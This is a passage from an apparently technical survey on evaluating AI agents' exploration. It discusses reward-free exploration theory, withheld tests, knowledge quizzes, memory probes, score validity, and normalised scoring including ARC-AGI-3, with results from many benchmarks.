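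One experiment added a summary to each observation, listing the cells the agent had visited, the open cells and the ready tasks. A simple program compiled the summary from the agent's earlier observations, so it contained no new information. With the summary, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose from 51.9% to 88.9%, and its exploration error fell from 0.172 to 0.030. Much of what looked like poor exploration was therefore a failure to keep track of places the models had already seen. An evaluator can run the same comparison to find out whether an agent needs a better search strategy or a better memory.

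Knowledge from outside the episode also complicates the judgement. An agent that finds a task called "Tomato Pasta" can guess what it will need, which it can't do from a random code like "B4KD". When Park and colleagues replaced the random codes with cooking terms, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45% on a small set of maps. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate stayed at 25%, while its exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241 and its exploitation error fell from 0.091 to 0.015. Each condition had only about 20 episodes, so the exact figures are uncertain. Random codes make it much clearer what an agent could have known, but they also remove knowledge it would normally be right to use.

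The distance in the gain rule, which Park and colleagues define simply as the shortest distance between two cells, can also bring hidden information into the judgement. Suppose the goal is ready, and the agent knows a route of 10 steps to it. Three steps in the other direction, over familiar ground, is an open cell that looks like the start of a shortcut. If the evaluator measures distances on the full map, the steps towards that cell count as gains if the shortcut is real and as exploitation errors if it is a dead end. The agent had the same information in both cases, so the evaluator would be judging it on the layout of cells it had never seen. To prevent this, the evaluator can count a move as an error only if it would be one on every map that fits the agent's observations.

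## Testing what the agent learned with tasks revealed afterwards

Judging an agent move by move requires the evaluator to decide what the agent could have known. The evaluator can instead test what the agent learned. The agent first explores without a task for a fixed number of steps. The evaluator then freezes whatever the agent has gathered, and only then reveals the test, which may be a reward, a task or a question. Because the agent doesn't know the test while it explores, it can't restrict itself to the parts of the environment that the test requires.

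Suppose an agent explores the building by agent C's route, along the upper row from room 1 and back along the lower row to room 5. The evaluator then returns it to room 1, picks one of the other seven rooms as the goal, and gives it four moves to get there. The agent doesn't know the room numbers, so the evaluator identifies the goal by the moment when the agent was there. Someone with the floor plan could reach any of the seven rooms in time. The agent can rely only on doors it has used, so it can reach rooms 2, 3, 4 and 8 within the limit, but it would need five moves to reach room 7 and seven to reach room 5. Its coverage is 100%, but it scores only 4/7, or 57%, on the withheld test because it never tried three of the ten doors. With a limit of seven moves it would have scored 100%, so the test has to be hard enough for the missing knowledge to matter.

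### Being ready for any reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, gave this protocol a formal definition. The agent first plays a number of episodes of *H* steps each, in an environment with *S* states and *A* actions. It observes the states but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act in the environment. It receives a reward function *r*, which assigns a reward between 0 and 1 to each action in each state, and computes a policy π̂ from the recorded data alone. The exploration was good enough if

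$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\star}(s_1; r) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1; r)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where *V*^π̂ is the expected return of π̂ from the starting state *s*₁, *V*\* is the best possible expected return, and ε is the loss that the evaluator tolerates. The same data must satisfy this condition for every reward function, with high probability, even if an opponent chooses each new reward after seeing how the agent handled the previous ones.

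Jin and colleagues' algorithm makes every state a temporary goal. For each state and each step of the episode, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, and uses an existing learning method to find policies that earn it. It then collects data by running policies drawn at random from these. For planning, it estimates from the data how often each action leads to each state, and passes the estimates to an ordinary planner together with the task's reward.

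Apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, this takes on the order of *H*⁵*S*²*A*/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of *H*²*S*²*A*/ε². If the agent knows the reward from the start, *H*²*SA*/ε² is enough, so not knowing it in advance adds a factor of *S*. For example, suppose an action leads at random to one of 100 rooms. An agent that knows the reward only has to estimate the average reward that the action brings, while an agent that may face any reward has to estimate the probability of reaching each room.

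A real evaluation has a limited number of tests. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm that handles *N* reward functions with a number of episodes that grows with *S* log *N* instead of *S*², where *S* is the number of states. For 100 tests, log *N* is about 4.6, so in an environment with thousands of states, an agent can pass them with far less data than it would need to be ready for every possible test.

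### What the data must cover

Jin and colleagues also show what kind of data is sufficient. Let *P*ₕ^π(*s*, *a*) be the probability that policy π is in state *s* at step *h* and takes action *a*, and let μₕ(*s*, *a*) be the same probability in the exploration data. The condition is

$$\max_{\pi,\,a} \frac{P_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH$$

for every state that some policy can reach at step *h* with a probability of at least δ = ε/(2*SH*²). The agent may ignore states that are harder to reach than that, because they can hardly affect anyone's return.

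With eight rooms, four directions and 12 steps, 2*SAH* is 768. If a policy can reach a room at a given step with certainty, the agent must try each direction from that room, at that step, in at least 1 of 768 episodes on average. For a tolerated loss of 0.1, the agent may ignore any room that it could reach in at most about 1 of 23,000 episodes. This requirement is much stricter than coverage, which requires only one visit to each room, whatever action the agent takes there. The agent that walked once round the building tried only one direction in each room it left.

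The number of states is a poor guide in large environments, where almost every camera image is different. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, propose a measure called L1-Coverage. Let *d*^π(*s*, *a*) be the probability of a state and action at a given step under policy π, and *d*^p(*s*, *a*) the probability under the mixture *p* of policies that the agent used to explore. With a small constant η, the measure is

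$$\Psi(p) = \sup_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\!\left[\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{p}(s,a) + \eta\, d^{\pi}(s,a)}\right]$$

Ψ measures how poorly the exploration data covers the policy it covers worst, so lower values are better. In the building, where moves always have the same result, only the reachable combination of room and direction that the agent tried least matters. If the agent was in that room and took that direction with probability 0.02, and η = 0.001, then Ψ = 1/0.021, or about 48. If the agent never tried the combination, Ψ is 1,000, the highest possible value.

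Amortila and colleagues prove that a low value limits the errors a planner can make later. Suppose *g* is the error of whatever the planner has learned from the data, and lies between 0 and *B*. For every policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[g] \le 2\sqrt{\Psi(p)\,\mathbb{E}^{p}[g^2]} + \Psi(p)\,\eta B$$

If *B* = 1 and the average squared error on the exploration data is 0.0001, the expected error under any other policy is at most 0.19 when Ψ is 48. When Ψ is 1,000, the bound is 1.6, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. The planner can be accurate on everything the agent saw and still be completely wrong about the direction the agent never tried.

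The best achievable value of Ψ can stay low even if the agent keeps seeing new images. If thousands of pictures come from eight rooms with four directions each, that value is at most 32, provided that each picture identifies its room. This condition fails in rooms 3 and 6, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to an agent that relies on the current picture alone.

Amortila and colleagues point out that the measure depends on the true environment, and that someone who hasn't explored yet may be unable to compute it. An evaluator with the floor plan can compute it for each agent without running any tests.

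### Who takes the test

The theory assumes a competent planner. An evaluator can imitate one by giving every agent's log to the same fixed executor, a program that acts in each agent's place in the second phase. Any difference in score then comes from what the agents collected. The exploitation oracle is an executor of this kind. But the log contains everything the agent observed, so an agent that forgot most of it still gets full credit. If the evaluator gives the executor the agent's own notes instead, the score also reflects how well the agent recorded its discoveries.

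The alternative is to test the agent that did the exploring. This shows how useful the exploration was to that agent, but a low score is harder to interpret, because the agent may have explored poorly or failed to use what it found. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), a study of language-model agents on command-line, programming and app tasks, reports that the agents consistently discovered solutions but rarely interacted with them. If such an agent took the test, its score would make its exploration look worse than it was.

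*ExplorationBench* (2026) shows how extra conditions can separate these causes. One of its two environments, AlienCode, is a small programming language whose manual is wrong. For example, a program that should print 100 prints 127. There are 31 such rules to discover. Each of ten AI systems explores for four rounds by writing programs and seeing what they print. After each round, the experimenters copy the conversation, take away the tools and give the copy 70 withheld programming tasks. They then delete the copy so the system can't learn from the test.

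The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the systems solved. The last column shows their results when they received the complete list of correct rules instead of exploring.

| System | Before exploring | After exploring: best of three runs | Mean of three runs | Worst run | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 49.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 73.8 | 69.5 |
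| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.4 | 79.0 | 39.7 | 6.2 | 79.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 | 79.0 | 38.7 | 5.7 | 53.8 |

The low scores before exploration show that the systems couldn't guess the rules from general knowledge of programming. Extra turns without feedback from the environment didn't help much either, and all ten systems scored between 0.5% and 11%. The later gains must therefore come from running programs.

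Giving a system the rules shows how well it can use them, but doesn't set an upper limit on how well it can do after exploring. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in its worst exploration run than when it was given the complete list of rules, so writing and running programs seems to have also taught it something about applying them. Even when a system had correctly stated every rule a task required, it solved the task only 73.4% of the time.

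The experimenters also replayed each system's best sequence of test programs to it, without letting it choose them. Nine of the ten systems scored lower than when they had explored for themselves. Choosing an experiment may help a system learn from it. But the experimenters compared the best of three runs with a single replay, so some of the drop could be due to luck in the best run.

Testing after every round also showed that more exploration can lower the agent's score. In 6 of the 30 runs on AlienCode, the final score was at least 3 points below an earlier one. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) also measures performance throughout exploration, and changes the rules along the way without telling the agent. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compares success on tasks with and without 100 steps of free exploration beforehand, and finds that poor exploration can make the agent less successful.

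### Tests in a changed environment

The evaluator also has to decide how much the test may differ from what the agent experienced. URLB, a benchmark from 2021, let agents explore without an objective and then gave them tasks in the same environment. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that this leaves out much of what an agent might understand, such as what would happen if the rules changed. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with three tests each, or 129 problems in total. The worlds include simple video games, growing plants and the strategy game Nim, and 17 of them involve chance.

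During exploration, the agent can move, click on a cell, wait or reset the world to its initial state. It receives no reward and decides when to stop. It knows from the start which type of test will follow, but not the details.

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent sees a recording with parts of the pictures hidden and selects the missing part of the last picture from six options. Guessing would be right one time in six.
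- In change detection, the agent acts in a version of the world in which one rule changes at some point, and has to report when. It gets full credit for the correct step, partial credit for a later one and nothing for an earlier one.
- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and can no longer reset the world.

Change detection is the clearest example of a test that requires knowing the rules. Suppose halfway through the test, the door down from room 2 starts leading to room 7 instead of room 6. An agent can notice this only if it learned where the door used to lead.

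Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people, 20 on each problem, and five language models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human score was higher than any model's in every world and on every type of test. But the human score for a problem is the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts, which the researchers chose because some participants made little effort, while each model had only one attempt. Planning and masked-frame prediction are scored 0 or 1, so the human score is 1 if five of the 20 people succeed, whereas a model with the same success rate would score 1 only a quarter of the time. The comparison therefore exaggerates the gap between people and models by an unknown amount.

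The record of the exploration phase is less affected by this problem. Resets and waiting each made up 12.5% of the different actions that people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. People also tended to repeat similar actions before and after a reset, as someone would to check whether the same cause has the same effect. Warrier and colleagues suggest that resets helped people test hypotheses, but they acknowledge that they can't show from their data that resets caused the better scores.

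They also found that the models often stuck to the rules inferred during exploration, even when they recognised that the test contradicted them. Better exploration wouldn't solve this problem, but the problem lowers the same score as poor exploration does, because in AutumnBench the explorer also takes the test.

### Asking the agent what it knows

A withheld test can also be a list of questions. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present a method called Task2Quiz. They built 30 text adventure games with 3 to 20 rooms and generated 1,967 questions from the games' data. The questions cover where an object is, which rooms are connected, in which direction a room lies, which key fits a lock, and whether something is open or locked.

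During the exploration phase, the agent works through a set of errands. There are 224 across all the games, and a program chose them so that together they lead through every reachable room and involve every object. The quiz therefore measures what the agent learns while doing errands, and an agent that completes them all will have seen most of the game without trying to explore.

The table shows the percentage of errands completed and of questions answered correctly by the four models without an additional memory system.

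| Model | Errands | Location questions | Open-or-locked questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 35.9 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2 | 62.9 | 35.7 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 27.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 63.4 | 43.7 | 58.6 |

Qwen3-32B completed the fewest errands by far but had the best quiz score. Liu and colleagues conclude that completing tasks and understanding the environment are different things. Another possible explanation is the scoring rule, which counts "non-answerable" as correct if the agent never came across the evidence for an answer. An agent that never leaves the first room could get almost everything right by answering "non-answerable" every time.

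Suppose a quiz about the building has 20 questions, and an agent also gets credit for admitting ignorance when it hasn't seen the evidence. One agent has seen the evidence for 18 questions. It answers 12 of those correctly and guesses wrongly on the two remaining questions, so it scores 60%. A second agent has seen the evidence for only four. It answers three of those correctly and admits ignorance on 10 of the other 16, so it scores 65% despite knowing nine fewer facts. Liu and colleagues confirm that models often got credit this way on questions about directions and connections, because they hadn't visited the necessary places.

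Their main conclusion is that too little exploration holds the agents back more than poor recall does. They infer this from the types of question. The agents did fairly well on questions about locations, which they can read off a single observation, and worst on questions that require an extra action, such as trying to open a box. But they did poorly on that last type even when they had seen the evidence, which lack of exploration can't explain. The conclusion is plausible, but the quiz score doesn't establish it. An evaluator could test it more directly by reporting how many questions the agent had seen evidence for and its accuracy on those questions.

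The quiz provides useful evidence on what to pass to the second phase. Liu and colleagues added three memory systems, which store and retrieve summaries of past events, to each of the three open models. In seven of the nine combinations, the model scored lower on the quiz than when it kept its full history. The memory systems may discard details that the questions ask about, so a poor score can come from the format of the memory as well as from the exploration.

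### Separating what was seen from what was recorded

*Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) measures each step between seeing something and using it. A vision-language model steers a simulated robot through an unfamiliar building during an evacuation alarm, keeps a map of the rooms and objects, and then chooses the safest room for people to gather in. The study covers 11 models, 16 buildings and 5,552 episodes.

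In one version, an external program stores the model's map and never loses an entry. In the other, the model has only its conversation history, and the experimenters ask it for its complete map every 10 steps, in a copy of the conversation that they then discard. If *W* is the share of the seen objects that the model ever recorded correctly, and *R* is the share of those that are still on the final map, then

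$$\text{map recall} = W \times R$$

Without the external map, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recorded 55% of the objects it saw and kept 76% of those, for a map recall of about 42%. For the open-weight models, average map recall fell from 56% with the external map to 29% without it. Objects the models never wrote down account for 15 of these 27 points, and objects they wrote down and later lost account for the other 12.

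The two versions also changed how the models explored. The table shows percentages, with the external map first and the conversation history second.

| Model | Rooms entered | Objects seen | Seen objects on the final map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98 / 100 | 80 / 81 | 90 / 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 / 95 | 57 / 78 | 77 / 43 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70 / 93 | 59 / 76 | 64 / 59 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 51 / 63 | 38 / 47 | 59 / 28 |

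With the external map, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each stopped before visiting every room in 74% of their episodes, compared with 21% and 10% respectively without it. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough estimate of how much of the building ended up on the final map. With the external map, that share rose from 34% to 44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but fell from 45% to 38% for GPT-6 Sol. Better storage therefore made up for less exploration in Claude Sonnet 5.5 but not in GPT-6 Sol, and a single score for the final map would have hidden both the better storage and the reduced exploration. The experimenters had disabled extended reasoning in these two models to save money, so the figures may underestimate what the models can do.

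Disturbances to the simulation affected the steps by different amounts. Strong darkness reduced the objects seen by 7 to 12 points on average and map recall by about 30. Dense smoke reduced the objects seen by 25 points for the open-weight models and 39 for the other models.

The last step, choosing a room, shows how models can use prior knowledge instead of exploration. When La Malfa and colleagues gave the models only the names and doors of the rooms, without objects or images, the models repeated their original choice about 60% of the time. When they swapped the names of the chosen room and another one, the open-weight models switched to the other room, which now had the original name, in 33% of cases, compared with 9% when nothing had changed. An evaluator who uses realistic names should therefore give the same test to an agent that hasn't explored, and count only how much the exploring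 agent improves on that agent's score.

### Reading the agent's memory with a probe

All these tests require the agent, or an executor, to do something with what it learned. If the evaluator has access to the agent's internal memory, it can measure the knowledge directly. Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019), in *World Discovery Models*, do this with a probe, a separate neural network that receives the agent's memory *b*ₜ and predicts the true state *x*ₜ of the environment. They call the probe's error the discovery loss:

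$$L_{\text{discovery}} = -\ln \hat p(x_t \mid b_t)$$

Suppose the building has a single prize, equally likely to be in any of the eight rooms. If the agent's memory contains nothing useful, the probe's best prediction gives each room a probability of 1/8, for a loss of ln 8, or 2.08. If the agent has seen four empty rooms and remembers them, the loss falls to ln 4, or 1.39. Once the agent has found the prize, the loss can fall to nearly 0, but it will rise again if the agent forgets where the prize was.

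The probe learns to predict the true state, and its training could leak information about that state to the agent. Neural networks learn from gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the error. If the probe's gradients flowed back into the agent's memory network, they would train that network to store exactly what the evaluator measures. Azar and colleagues therefore block the gradients between the two networks, so the probe learns to read the memory without changing it or the agent's behaviour.

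They used the probe to test a new intrinsic reward, called NDIGO, which pays the agent when its latest observation improves its prediction of a later one. If *hₜ* is the agent's history up to step *t*, *o* an observation and *L* the prediction error, the reward is

$$r = L(o_{t+H} \mid h_{t-1}) - L(o_{t+H} \mid h_t)$$

where *H* is now the number of steps the agent predicts ahead, and both predictions take its actions in between into account. Random noise doesn't help to predict anything, so the two errors are about equal and the reward is close to zero. Xie and colleagues paid their agent for a similar improvement, but measured it with privileged information. Azar and colleagues keep the true state out of the reward and use it only in the probe.

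In one experiment, the agent could see 5 × 5 cells of a world with five rooms. One room contained an object that stayed still throughout an episode, and another contained one that jumped about at random. An agent rewarded for prediction error had the random object in view for an average of 158 of 400 steps and almost never saw the still one. NDIGO with *H* = 4 had the still object in view for 300 steps, and its discovery loss for that object was less than a tenth of the best older method's.

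How long an agent looks at an object is a poor measure of what it retains. In an experiment with two objects that bounced predictably between walls, NDIGO with *H* = 1 had each object in view for about half as long as the older method did. Its discovery loss was still much lower, because its memory could keep track of an object that was out of sight. It also found both objects earlier, which probably explains some of the difference.

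No value of *H* was best everywhere. When one object moved at random, one cell at a time, only the agent with *H* = 4 ignored it and found the stationary object. But in a maze of six rooms, only the agents with *H* = 1 and *H* = 2 reached the last room.

A low discovery loss can also come from what the probe learned in training. In the first experiment, the still object was always in the upper room, which has 48 cells. The probe could learn this from its training targets and achieve a loss of ln 48, or 3.87, for an agent that had never left the starting room. An evaluator should train a second probe that receives no memory and credit the agent only with the difference between the two probes' losses.

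Even then, the probe shows only that the information is in the memory, and the agent may be unable to use it. Probing also requires access to the agent's internal values, which the providers of most commercial language models don't allow. For those models, the evaluator can question the model in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, but the answers also depend on how well the model can put its knowledge into words.

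## Checking that the score measures exploration

An evaluator can compute a score correctly and still measure the wrong thing. A probe's score may reflect what the probe learned in its own training, and a quiz may reward an agent for admitting ignorance. The validity of a score is the degree to which it measures what the evaluator claims. A valid exploration score should broadly agree with other measures of exploration and predict success on withheld tests. It should also stay the same when only something unrelated to exploration changes, and support the same conclusions in new environments.

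### Several measures on the same agents

In *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration*, Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman sent simulated robots through 3D scans of real buildings and scored them on six measures. Three count the floor area, objects and landmarks (such as a decorated fireplace) that a robot visited. The other three are withheld tests, in which the robot has to travel efficiently to a given point, work out where a photograph was taken, and predict what it would see from a given place. The executors for these tests were standard programs that used each robot's exploration data.

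Four of the methods learned from different intrinsic rewards. Curiosity rewards prediction errors, novelty rewards visiting rarely visited places, coverage rewards seeing rarely seen areas, and reconstruction rewards better predictions of unseen views. In small, cluttered homes and offices, coverage did best, followed by reconstruction, novelty and curiosity. In much larger buildings, novelty came first and curiosity was still last, so the results are more consistent about which method is worst than about which is best.

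Within the large buildings, the best method also depended on the measure. Novelty found the most objects, but a hand-written rule of heading for the edge of the known area did best at locating photographs and predicting views. The methods' scores were much closer together on the navigation test than on the other measures. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that efficient navigation requires knowing about obstacles and dead ends, which none of the methods rewards a robot for finding.

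Two measures can disagree and both be valid, since an agent can explore well for one purpose and poorly for another. Agreement between measures can also be weaker evidence than it seems. A robot that travels further will usually see more floor, objects and landmarks, so these three measures are not independent.

### Why a correlation can prove little

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) recorded seven agents in three Atari games and five of those agents in Minecraft, giving 26 agent-game pairs. They calculated three measures from the recordings. Input entropy is the entropy of visits, calculated over images instead of rooms. Information gain is how much the recording reveals about the game's rules, and empowerment is how strongly the agent's actions influence what it sees next. They correlated each measure with the game's reward and with similarity to human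 players, defined as the number of distinct images that both the agent and the people saw, divided by the number that either saw.

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The strong correlations with human similarity may come almost entirely from one of the seven agents, which did nothing and scored lowest on every measure. In Montezuma's Revenge, the published values give a correlation of 0.83 between input entropy and human similarity across all seven agents, but only 0.05 without the idle one. Input entropy in that game therefore distinguished the idle agent from the rest, but barely indicated which of the other six played most like a person. Matusch and colleagues warn that the correlations for single games are not statistically significant.

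A similar problem arises when no agent can solve the task without exploring. Suppose an agent in the building succeeds only if it carries the 10 from room 8 back to room 1. Six agents never manage to open a door, and six walk to room 8 and back. Coverage then correlates perfectly with success, but so does the number of doors opened. The correlation would be just as perfect if the six successful agents had known the route from the start, and so had gained no information and done no exploring.

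Park and colleagues found that exploration errors were closely related to success, but this is weak evidence that the score measures exploration, because any measure of how well an agent gets around their map would probably have predicted success. An evaluator can make the comparison more demanding by leaving out agents that can't operate the environment at all, and by checking whether the score still predicts success among agents with similar general ability. It is better still to change only the exploration and keep everything else the same.

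### Changing only the exploration

*Thinking on Maps* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came close to such an experiment. Language-model agents explored simplified street maps of 15 cities, seeing only 5 × 5 cells at a time, and then answered questions about directions, distances and routes. The experimenters imposed one of three strategies for choosing the next destination: the nearest little-explored place, a random visible place, or the next place on a fixed list. A program then moved the agent there by the shortest road. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

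| Strategy | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4.5 | Qwen-3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 43.9 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 61.1 | 43.6 |
| Random visible | 45.8 | 79.4 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 47.5 |
| Fixed list | 44.5 | 79.2 | 62.5 | 53.1 | 48.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that exploration has a limited effect on the accuracy of later reasoning. The choice of exploration strategy made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the gap between the best and worst strategies was eight or nine percentage points for Claude 4.5 and Qwen-3. Each accuracy was measured on 360 questions. If the questions were independent, the 95% interval for Claude's nine-point gap would run from about 2 to 16 points. Many questions concern the same city, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

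The experiment also tested less than its conclusion suggests. Under every strategy, the agent continued until it had visited every place. The order of the visits mattered only modestly for most models, but the experiment didn't test whether an agent that misses half of the map does worse. An evaluator could test this by stopping every agent after the same number of steps and then asking the questions.

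On some tasks, the score barely depends on the agent's route. In *STEMGym* (2026), agents decide which parts of a sample to examine with a simulated electron microscope while limiting the radiation dose. On one material, three agents with visibly different routes scored 0.301, 0.377 and 0.394. The paper treats these scores as similar and concludes that "navigation is noise". The random route scored lowest, so the route may have a modest effect. But a task score that hardly changes with the route can't be used to validate a measure of exploration.

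### Changes that should leave the score alone

Matusch and colleagues found that input entropy was clearly not a valid measure of exploration in Minecraft. An agent that acted at random had the highest input entropy, at 16.2, compared with 14.8 for an agent trained to seek unfamiliar images. Turning the camera at random produces many different images without taking the agent anywhere new.

The same effect can occur in the building. Suppose each room looks different in each of the four directions. An agent that stays in room 1 and turns on the spot sees four pictures equally often, so the entropy of its observations is 2 bits. An agent that always faces the same way but divides its time equally between four rooms also gets 2 bits, provided the four pictures are different. If the evaluator calculates entropy from room numbers instead, the first agent gets 0 bits and the second still gets 2.

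An evaluator can also repaint the walls or rotate the whole floor plan by 90 degrees. Neither makes a building harder to explore, so if the score shifts a lot, the score depends on something besides exploration. Rotation would probably cause a large shift for the language models that preferred to move up and right in text grids.

The quality of an agent's map can also affect its score. Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the robots explore with maps estimated from camera data, and again with accurate information about where they could move. The table shows the area visited in the large buildings as a fraction of the area visited by the best explorer with full knowledge of the layout.

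| Method | Estimated map | Accurate map |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.622 | 0.599 |
| Heading for the edge of the known area | 0.579 | 0.748 |

Novelty scores higher than the second method with the estimated map but clearly lower with the accurate one. The second method chose where to go by the same rule in both cases, so its lower score with the estimated map comes from errors in the map. That score is useful if the real robot will have an imperfect map, but it measures mapping and exploration together.

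Prior knowledge can look like efficient exploration because it reduces the number of steps an agent needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an example of such knowledge from the ARC Prize Foundation's earlier benchmarks, which consist of puzzles on coloured grids. Gemini 3 Deep Think received the puzzles as numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Its reasoning still used the benchmark's own colour for each number. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included many such puzzles.

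Besides giving the same test to an agent that hasn't explored, an evaluator can build a version of the environment where prior knowledge leads to the wrong guess. If the evaluator moves the 10 from room 8 to room 4 and the agent still heads for room 8, it is relying on what it knew beforehand. Whether that is a fault depends on what the agent is for. A rescue robot, for example, should know that buildings usually have stairs.

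### Chance, the ceiling and simple strategies

An evaluator can build the comparison with random movement into the score itself. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the formula

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{random score}}$$

where 0 means no better than random and 1 means as good as the ceiling. Their ceiling is an explorer that knows the layout and takes the shortest routes between chosen places.

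In Treasure Rooms, the test by Grams and colleagues, the random walk covered 69.11% of the rooms, GPT-4o 54.33% and o1-mini 87.73%. With a ceiling of 100%, the two models score

$$\frac{54.33 - 69.11}{100 - 69.11} \approx -0.48, \qquad \frac{87.73 - 69.11}{100 - 69.11} \approx 0.60$$

The minus sign makes it obvious that GPT-4o covered less than the random walk, although it found its good balls earlier.

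The normalised score depends on the ceiling. If a perfect explorer could reach only 90% of the rooms within the step limit, o1-mini's score would be 0.89 instead of 0.60. The random score also has to be accurate, which requires many random runs with the same step limit. If it were off by three percentage points, o1-mini's score would be 0.56 or 0.64. When random movement covers 95% of the rooms, each point of coverage changes the normalised score by 0.2, so small fluctuations look important.

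The order of calculation also affects the score. Suppose random movement covers 90% of a small building and 30% of a large one, while an agent covers 95% and 40%. The normalised scores are 0.50 and 0.14, which average 0.32. Averaging the coverage first and then normalising gives 0.19. Normalising each building separately gives both buildings equal weight, but it makes the average especially sensitive to the small building's random score.

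Beating random movement is a low standard. In *Failing to Explore*, simple strategies that take only a few lines of code outperformed language models. The tasks were HillSearch, where the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve; TreeSearch, where it looks for the best node in a tree with some branches that start well but barely improve; and MaxSatSearch, where it sets 15 true-or-false variables to satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible. The simple strategy for HillSearch spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found.

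The table shows the average reward as a fraction of the best possible. The GPT-5 models used minimal reasoning.

| Task | Queries | Simple strategy | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 36 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| HillSearch | 48 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| TreeSearch | 36 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| TreeSearch | 60 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
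| MaxSatSearch | 48 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Without the simple strategy's score for comparison, a reader might take GPT-5's 0.77 on TreeSearch for a good result. The comparison somewhat favors the simple strategies, because the people who wrote them also designed the traps. The models are also older, so the table is better evidence for the value of a baseline than for what language models can do now. The rewards aren't adjusted for chance, so they don't show how much better a model did than random guessing.

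### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games on grids of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. To limit the influence of prior knowledge, the designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, and kept the games' descriptive names secret. They also aimed for levels that a random player would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed easier opening levels. The random score is therefore close to zero, so subtracting it would make almost no difference.

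The benchmark compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed on their first attempt. If *h* is the human figure for a level and *a* the agent's, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

This is the official scorer's formula as *VISTA* (2026) gives it. The foundation's paper prints the limit inside the square, which would allow scores up to 1.32, but its explanation also gives 115% as the maximum. An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more, so in a game with *n* levels of which the agent completes the first *k*, the game score is

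$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 actions for each. An agent completes only the first three levels, in 20 actions each, so each of the three scores 25% and the game score is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25/15 = 10%. If it had completed those three levels in 10 actions each, it would have scored 40%. The foundation stops a run when the agent has used five times as many actions on a level as people need.

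The count includes both the actions an agent uses to learn the rules and those it uses to carry out its plan. An agent that explores for 15 actions and then needs 5 more to finish gets the same score as one that explores for 5 and needs 15 more. The score therefore measures how efficiently an agent learns and solves a game, and exploration is only one part of that.

The human figure is the median among those who completed the level, using the slower of the two middle players if the number of players is even. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation required only two of them to finish it, so the figure for a late level may come from very few people. Where no human data exist, researchers need another reference. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) uses 70% of the step limit for a different set of mazes, and describes this as a pragmatic threshold rather than a calibrated human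 baseline.

### One model with two scores

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model on its official leaderboard scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two much higher scores for one model, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same 55 games from the semi-private set. These two scores differ mainly because of the harness, the program that connects the model to the game and determines what the model receives at each turn.

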